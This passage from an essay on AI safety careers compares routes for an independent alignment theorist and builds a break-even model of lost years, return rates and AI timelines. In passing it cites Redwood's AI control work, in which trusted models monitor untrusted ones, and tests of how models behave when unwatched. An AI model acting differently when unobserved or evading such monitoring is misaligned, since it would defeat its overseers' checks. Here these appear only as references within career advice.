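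Conceptual work can still win a hearing when it helps a company carry out its existing plans. Shah thinks people should do research that only helps to understand a phenomenon, but says a company is unlikely to use it unless it bears on a core problem. When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control and praised its concepts. Redwood distinguished between models that can be trusted and models that can't, and showed how to compare different ways of using trusted models to watch untrusted ones. These concepts caught on because they helped Google DeepMind monitor its AI systems, which it had always planned to do. Following Mayer's theory would have meant building a different kind of AI.

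Redwood is also an organisation with staff and a reputation, so its success is weaker evidence of what one unknown person can achieve. But an outsider needs only one reader inside the company to try the test. If it works, that reader will have seen the outsider's judgement, which could also help the outsider get a job. Shah said that a flood of applications written with AI had made his team less likely to advertise openly, although it advertised openly again in July.

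### Managing other people's research

Research managers help fellows and their mentors plan projects, solve problems and finish on time. They can do this well without being great researchers, but 80,000 Hours reports that organisations struggle to find them, partly because most people who care about AI safety would rather do research.

One researcher who had managed six groups on a fellowship recommends doing that work on a contract of about three months to people who have done some research but have no permanent job. A manager with five groups works with five mentors and 15 to 20 fellows, and sees five projects succeed or fail. A researcher would need more than a year to take part in that many projects. The mentors can later recommend the manager to their employers, and some of the fellows will later work for organisations that the manager would like to join.

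By the same account, managers make no progress on their own agendas, may lose momentum on existing projects, and can find the work emotionally tiring. The researcher also admits that the account should have covered the alternative, being a fellow, more fully, and thinks that anyone without a first-author paper should probably write one before managing others. Still, the interruption lasts only three months, and a theorist who meets 20 researchers has a fair chance of finding one who wants to discuss the theory on Saturday mornings.

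The shortage doesn't make these posts easy to get. In *Research Manager* (2026), MATS asks for two to five years' experience in management, research, governance or mentoring. In *Research Manager, AI Safety*, CBAI, a Massachusetts nonprofit, offers $100,000 to $145,000 a year for a job that combines managing research with running the programme. Mayer had some relevant experience, having led one project at AI Safety Camp. As with engineering, though, the job would show mentors that he is reliable but not whether his theory is any good.

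### Working alone with AI agents

Mayer's adviser wanted him to supply engineering to an organisation in exchange for a hearing. A researcher can now buy a lot of engineering from AI agents instead. In Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervisors, agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, the $90,000 Mayer wanted for his partner would pay for 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, and the 60 hours in one of AE Studio's trials would cost $1,350. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of an engineer's, but it is so much cheaper that a researcher could waste many agent hours and still spend less.

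Agents remove one of an experimenter's main reasons to join an organisation, because they can build a test of how models behave when unwatched, run it on a dozen public models and plot the results while the researcher is at another job. They can't give an outsider access to a company's unreleased models or usage records, so researchers still need a job at the company or a collaborator there to study some questions.

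Agents might also help a theorist get a hearing. If Mayer's theory were precise enough to program, agents could try to build the Minecraft algorithm he imagined, and he would learn something even if they failed. Agents can also write proofs that a computer checks, so the reader doesn't have to look for errors in the logic. The reader still has to decide whether the definitions capture anything important about intelligence, which was always the slow part.

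Choosing what to work on remains difficult, and at Anthropic models seldom improved on a next step that a researcher had chosen well. An organisation has colleagues who ask why a question matters, whereas a lone researcher with agents can spend months executing a bad idea well. Mayer knew that he drifted into technical topics that turned out not to matter, and an agent that will explain any of them immediately could make this worse. But he might program one to ask him every morning what he is trying to find out. He could test in a week whether this helps him the way a human partner did.

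AI agents have also made polished work less impressive. Google DeepMind once put a trap for language models in its application form, and it also caught about 5% of human applicants. Shah doubted he could design a new one that wouldn't catch many more people. Readers of research agendas have the same problem, so they too will probably rely more on recommendations, and a researcher who works alone has nobody to recommend them.

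Keeping a dangerous idea secret is also harder, because a theorist who asks a company's model to develop it sends it to that company's computers. Running a downloadable model on one's own machine avoids this, but the model is weaker.

### The routes compared

The odds below come from different groups of applicants. It may be easier to be among the 3% chosen from thousands of beginners than among the 5% chosen from experienced engineers.

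| Route | Time it takes | Odds | Pay | Credibility gained | Freedom kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering job | A year or more | Perhaps 1 in 20, even for a qualified applicant | $180,000 to $240,000 at AE Studio; more at OpenAI | Strong among colleagues, mostly for skill | Little, unless the agenda is close to the employer's |
| Independent grant | Months of public writing, then a day to apply | No recent figures | About $90,000 for Wentworth in 2021 | Whatever the published work earns | Almost complete |
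| Fellowship | Two to three months | Often below 3%; 5.5% at MATS | $5,000 a month plus living costs at MATS | A calibrated reference | Some, within a mentor's interests |
| Founding an organisation | Years | Unknown; funders want credibility first | Whatever the founder can raise | High if it succeeds | Full choice of agenda, but less time for it |
| Borrowing AE Studio's team | About four hours over two weeks | Six places in 2026 | $1,000 | A test result, and a team that knows the idea | Complete, if the idea is quick to test |
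| Research for companies to use | Months per project | Better for tests and datasets than for theory | None | High if a company adopts the work | Limited to problems companies care about |
| Contract research management | About three months | Employers ask for two to five years' experience | $100,000 to $145,000 a year for a longer-term post at CBAI | About five mentors know the person's judgement | Almost none during the contract |
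| Working alone with agents | No waiting | Open to anyone who can pay | None; about $22.50 per agent hour | Only what the results earn | Complete |

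## How much would the job have to help to be worth the lost years?

A researcher who takes the engineering job gives up some years of their own work in the hope that the credibility they earn will make their later years worth more. Whether this is a good trade depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured. All the numbers in the model below are assumptions, but it illustrates which quantities matter most.

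### The break-even point

Let H be the number of years in which the researcher's own work can still matter. It might stop mattering because AI systems take over the research, or because events have settled how advanced AI turns out. Let T be the years spent as an engineer, v the value of a year of the researcher's own work now, and e the value of a year of their engineering. After T years, the researcher returns to their own agenda with probability r and otherwise remains an engineer. If they return, each year of their own work is worth m times as much as before, because people now read it or because they have become better at it.

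Staying independent is worth Hv. Joining is worth

Te + (H − T)[rmv + (1 − r)e].

Suppose the job lasts two years, half of those who take it go back, and the engineering is worth nothing, which is roughly what the commenter who wrote "approximately 0%" believed. If H is 10, staying is worth 10v and joining is worth 8 × 0.5 × mv, or 4mv, so joining is better only if the job makes the later work more than 2.5 times as valuable. If H is 4, the job has to make the later work more than four times as valuable.

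| Assumptions | m must exceed, if H = 10 | m must exceed, if H = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year job, r = 0.5, e = 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| The same, but e is half of v | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| The same as the top row, but r = 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| The same as the top row, but a one-year job | 2.2 | 2.7 |

When e is zero, the threshold is H/(H − T) multiplied by 1/r. With ten years left, the two lost years raise the threshold by a factor of 1.25, and the 50% chance of never going back raises it by a factor of 2. On a long horizon, the risk of not returning therefore matters more than the lost years, although people who object to the job usually talk about the lost years. With four years left, both factors are 2.

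The formula also assumes that the researcher already has an offer. If they spend half a year applying full-time, they might have a 20% chance of getting the job, with 7.5 years left after it, and an 80% chance of ending up where they started, with 9.5 years left instead of 10. With H at 10 and e at zero, applying is then worth (0.75m + 7.6)v, so m has to exceed 3.2 instead of 2.5 for applying to be worthwhile. Applying in the evenings without neglecting their research avoids nearly all of this increase.

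Preparation can take much longer than applying. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but says that others may need several years to build their skills first. With two years of preparation and two in the job, T is 4. The threshold is then 3.3 if H is 10, and if H is 4, no time is left for the agenda.

A job could make a researcher's work 2.5 times as valuable if nobody reads that work now. If the chance that anyone builds on it is 5% now and would be 15% after two years in a respected team, m is 3. For someone like Wentworth, who already had readers and grants, m would be close to 1.

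A good partner might raise m further. Mayer estimated that a collaborator multiplied his productivity by 15 to 50, and recalled Wentworth giving a figure of three to five for working with a regular partner, David Lorell. A researcher who met such a partner at work, and left with them, would exceed most of the thresholds above. But Mayer had already met several people at AI Safety Camp who would have worked with him full-time if he could pay them. The job should get credit only for the part of m that the researcher could not gain with less time away from their agenda. A three-month fellowship after which 80% of people return to their agenda would break even at an m of about 1.3, whether H is 10 or 4.

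### The chance that the agenda is right

So far v has been a single number, but a year spent on a mistaken theory is worth very little. Let p be the probability that the agenda is sound, and let V now be the value of a year's work on a sound agenda. Then v is pV. Suppose that V is 10 and a year of engineering is worth 1. Keep H at 10, T at 2 and r at 0.5.

| p | Staying is worth | Joining is worth | Joining wins if |
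|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6 + 2m | always |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 + 4m | m is above 1 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 6 + 8m | m is above 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 6 + 20m | m is above 2.2 |

At p = 0.05, the job is the better choice even if it adds nothing to the researcher's later work. At p = 0.5, it has to more than double the value of that work. Most of the rise in this threshold happens between p = 0.05 and p = 0.2. Above that, even a much more confident researcher faces a similar threshold, since it can never pass 2.5.

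This explains most of the disagreement in the comments on *Fund me please*. The person who thought Mayer would be "approximately 0%" as useful in an engineering job was comparing e with pV. On the figures above, engineering is 20% as useful as Mayer's own work if p is 0.5, and twice as useful if p is 0.05. The commenter who replied that most would-be solvers "are probably wrong" was arguing only for a lower p. Two people could agree about how useful engineers are, how long the field has and how many researchers go back to their agendas, and still give Mayer opposite advice because they disagree about p.

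Someone who accepts a low p can still defend the agenda by raising V. If a sound theory of intelligence is worth 100 a year instead of 10, a 5% chance of having one is as good as a 50% chance was before. Mayer's admirer, who backed the project despite its long odds, may have reasoned like this. Large values of V deserve some suspicion, because anyone can assign one to any agenda. (If the engineering is worth exactly nothing, p and V both cancel out, and only H, T, r and m matter.)

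### Estimating one's own chances

Most people overrate their own ideas, so a researcher should start from how often agendas like theirs succeed. Ngo writes in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) that "most research won't succeed", and that this applies to whole research directions as well as single projects. He thinks success is even rarer and more concentrated in alignment theory than in the rest of the field, because it seems to take exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine learning theory and good philosophical judgement. He was not optimistic about any of the theoretical directions he listed, but thought even a partial success could be a big deal. A theorist who accepts this should start with a p of at most a few per cent.

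Each piece of evidence then raises or lowers that figure, depending on how much more likely the evidence is if the agenda is sound than if it isn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of agendas are sound. An experienced theorist reads one closely and finds no fatal flaw, which would happen with 80% of sound agendas and 20% of unsound ones. The evidence is four times as likely if the agenda is sound, so p rises from 2% to about 7.5%. If a second theorist reads it without knowing the first one's verdict and also finds no flaw, p rises to about 25%. In the example above, the job is the better choice at 7.5% whatever it adds, but at 25% it has to nearly double the value of the later work. The two readings would take ten hours in total and could change how the researcher should spend two years.

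A friend's praise changes p much less. If the friend would endorse 90% of sound agendas and 70% of unsound ones, p rises from 2% to only 2.6%. The researcher's own confidence hardly changes p. Ngo suggests that someone who is unusually good at a kind of work may eventually wonder why everyone else is missing the point. That feeling may help people find out what they are good at, but people with mistaken theories have it too, and a few top researchers who commented on Ngo's draft had never had it.

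Ngo's other test is harder for an unsound theory to pass. He tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until it leads to working code or proven theorems, and to expect to do that part themselves. Because a correct proof can still be about the wrong thing, he also advises looking hard for the core intuition for why a direction should succeed, and warns that mathematics can hide the lack of one. Mayer could try this without a job by writing down one prediction his theory makes that a rival doesn't, then building the smallest program that would show which theory is right. If 50% of sound theories and 5% of unsound ones would pass such a test, a pass would raise p from 2% to 17%.

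Experts disagree too much for any single verdict to settle the matter. Ngo lists Wentworth's work on natural abstractions among the directions he thinks newcomers overrate, yet the Long-Term Future Fund had funded Wentworth's research several times. 80,000 Hours warns researchers not to assume that other people's work is unhelpful because it seemed so after a skim, and a researcher should discount quick rejections of their own agenda for the same reason. They need a reader who gives reasons they can check. Someone who can't find a willing reader could offer a specialist $1,000 for five hours and ask for the strongest objection rather than an overall opinion, so that the specialist has no reason to be polite.

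### How many years are left?

Credibility helps only if there is time to use it. Suppose again that the job lasts two years, the chance of going back is even, and the engineering is worth nothing. If m is 3, joining beats staying only if H is more than six years.

Many of the field's career advisers now think it could be less. In 2025 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, because it thought something like AGI could plausibly arrive within several years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder, told Qureshi (2026) in May that forecasters whose records he respected had put the chance of AI research being automated during 2026 at about 10%, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic had put it at 60% by the end of 2028. That is about two years from now, which is the whole length of the job in the model. If research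 by people stopped mattering then, an engineer who joined today would not get back to their agenda in time, and joining would be better only if e was larger than v.

Todd planned around three scenarios, which 80,000 Hours published. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030. In another, bottlenecks delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls for perhaps several decades. He said that the longer these developments take, the better it is to build career capital, his term for the skills, contacts and reputation that make later work more useful.

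A researcher who can't tell which scenario is right can use the average H. Staying and joining both gain a fixed amount with every extra year, so only the average affects the comparison, provided that no scenario ends before the job does. If there is a 60% chance that H is 2 and a 40% chance that it is 10, the average is 5.2, and with e at zero, m has to exceed 3.25. If the 40% is instead split evenly between 10 years and 30, the average rises to 9.2 and the threshold falls to about 2.6, although two years is still the most likely outcome. People who plan only for the most likely scenario will therefore invest too little in credibility, at least if a year of work is equally valuable in every scenario.

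It may not be. Todd reported an argument that the fast scenarios deserve more weight, because the world would be least prepared for them and each person's work would count for more. If a year of work is worth three times as much in the two-year scenario, the threshold in the 60:40 case rises from 3.25 to 4.75. He weighed this against how much people's ability to help can grow. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to do 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. As a compromise, he suggested planning for a future slightly longer than the fastest scenario, with younger people leaning towards the medium one and established people towards the short one. Mayer, who had little standing in the field, was closer to the younger group. But Todd's example involves ten years of promotion, and two years of running other people's experiments will rarely multiply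 anyone's influence by ten.

*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* bases its calculation on a similar assumption. The post is by a first-year university student choosing between rushing into alignment research and staying in education. Using made-up numbers, the student values rushing at 5 if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, and the slower path at 0 if they are short and 50 if they are medium. Rushing is better only for someone at least 91% sure that timelines are short. The student invites readers to substitute their own numbers, and the 50 most deserves scrutiny. If it were 5, rushing would be better for anyone more than 38% sure.

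Lawsen (2023) argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that timelines matter less than people think when deciding whether to do a doctorate. In one of Lawsen's examples, a six-year delay leaves a career with 45% of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a little more than twice as effective. One reader objected that this treats work as equally valuable in every year before AGI. The field was probably growing by more than 40% a year, so an extra researcher would count for less later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year would achieve far less than ten people working for ten years. If each year's delay makes work 15% less valuable, the threshold for the two-year job rises from 2.5 to about 3.1 when H is 10. Other effects lower the threshold. People who work shortly before AGI arrives will have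 a better idea of what it looks like, and a research lead may achieve more once there are more juniors to direct.

Recent advice puts more weight on acting soon. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* notes that a doctorate takes three to seven years and suggests direct work instead for people who mainly want skills or credibility and think timelines may be short. An engineering job and independent research would both count as direct work, so this advice favours the job over a doctorate but not over independent research. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* says its most practical piece of advice is to learn to use AI to solve real problems. Engineers at alignment organisations do that every day, but an unaffiliated researcher with a few AI agents can do it too.

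*Policy career planning in the age of imminent*, written around August 2026 for people who work on AI policy, puts the chance that AI could fully automate AI research within a year at about 10%, considers it likely in around four years, and calls a six-year doctorate "insane" on those assumptions. Most of a person's influence may come in a few short periods when decision-makers suddenly want ideas, as they did when COVID spread in March 2020. This challenges the model, which spreads value evenly over the years. If a company will choose its approach to alignment in one hectic month, an engineer who already works there and is trusted could have more influence in that month than in years of independent work. But the post also describes people becoming leading experts on a narrow policy question within 12 months, which suggests that some people can build credibility quickly without first working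 as an engineer for someone else.

H also depends partly on politics. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told Reed that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within two to three years. Even though the horizon may be that short, he wants the world to pursue a much broader range of alignment research, including theory. He also wants it to slow AI development. If governments did slow it, years in an engineering job would be more worthwhile.

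All these estimates could change within months, so it matters that an engineer can leave. Someone who expects to have ten years left and revises that to four after a year in the job can resign, whereas an independent researcher who decides there is more time than they thought still has to get a job offer. This favours joining, but only for people who would resign if their estimate fell.

### What the model leaves out

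The model doesn't include income, which decides the question for some people. Staying independent is worth Hv only if the researcher can cover their living costs for H years. If their savings would run out after one year, the alternative to an alignment job is an ordinary job, which would displace their research agenda just as much.

A salary could also pay for a partner. If Mayer saved $45,000 a year for two years, he could pay his partner for one year. Assume that m is 1, e is zero, H is 10, and the chance that he goes back is 0.5. If the partner made him 15 times as productive, as he believed, joining would be worth 0.5 × (15 + 7), or 11 years of his present work, compared with 10 for staying. If the partner made him five times as productive, the top of the range he recalled for Wentworth, joining would be worth 6 years.

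The model also assumes that researchers with sound agendas are no more likely to go back than those with unsound ones. This assumption is too pessimistic if colleagues can tell the difference. If p is 0.5 and the half who go back are exactly those with sound agendas, the threshold for m falls from 2.2 to 1.1, because nobody spends the remaining eight years on an unsound agenda. If instead the people with sound agendas gave up and the others went back, no value of m would make the job worthwhile. A fair comparison would also count what a researcher learns alone, since an independent theorist may also find a flaw in their agenda within two years, particularly after paying someone to look for it.

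Work on the side also lowers the threshold, and by more for experimenters than for theorists. The engineer who wanted to study how models detect an audience could spend about 15 hours a week on her own question, including paid hours that also served it. If she did so for as long as she remained an engineer, and the rest of her engineering was worth nothing, m would have to exceed only 1.9 when H is 10. With Mayer's five weekend hours, m would have to exceed 2.3, assuming he gets as much done in an hour on Saturday as in an hour of uninterrupted weekday work.
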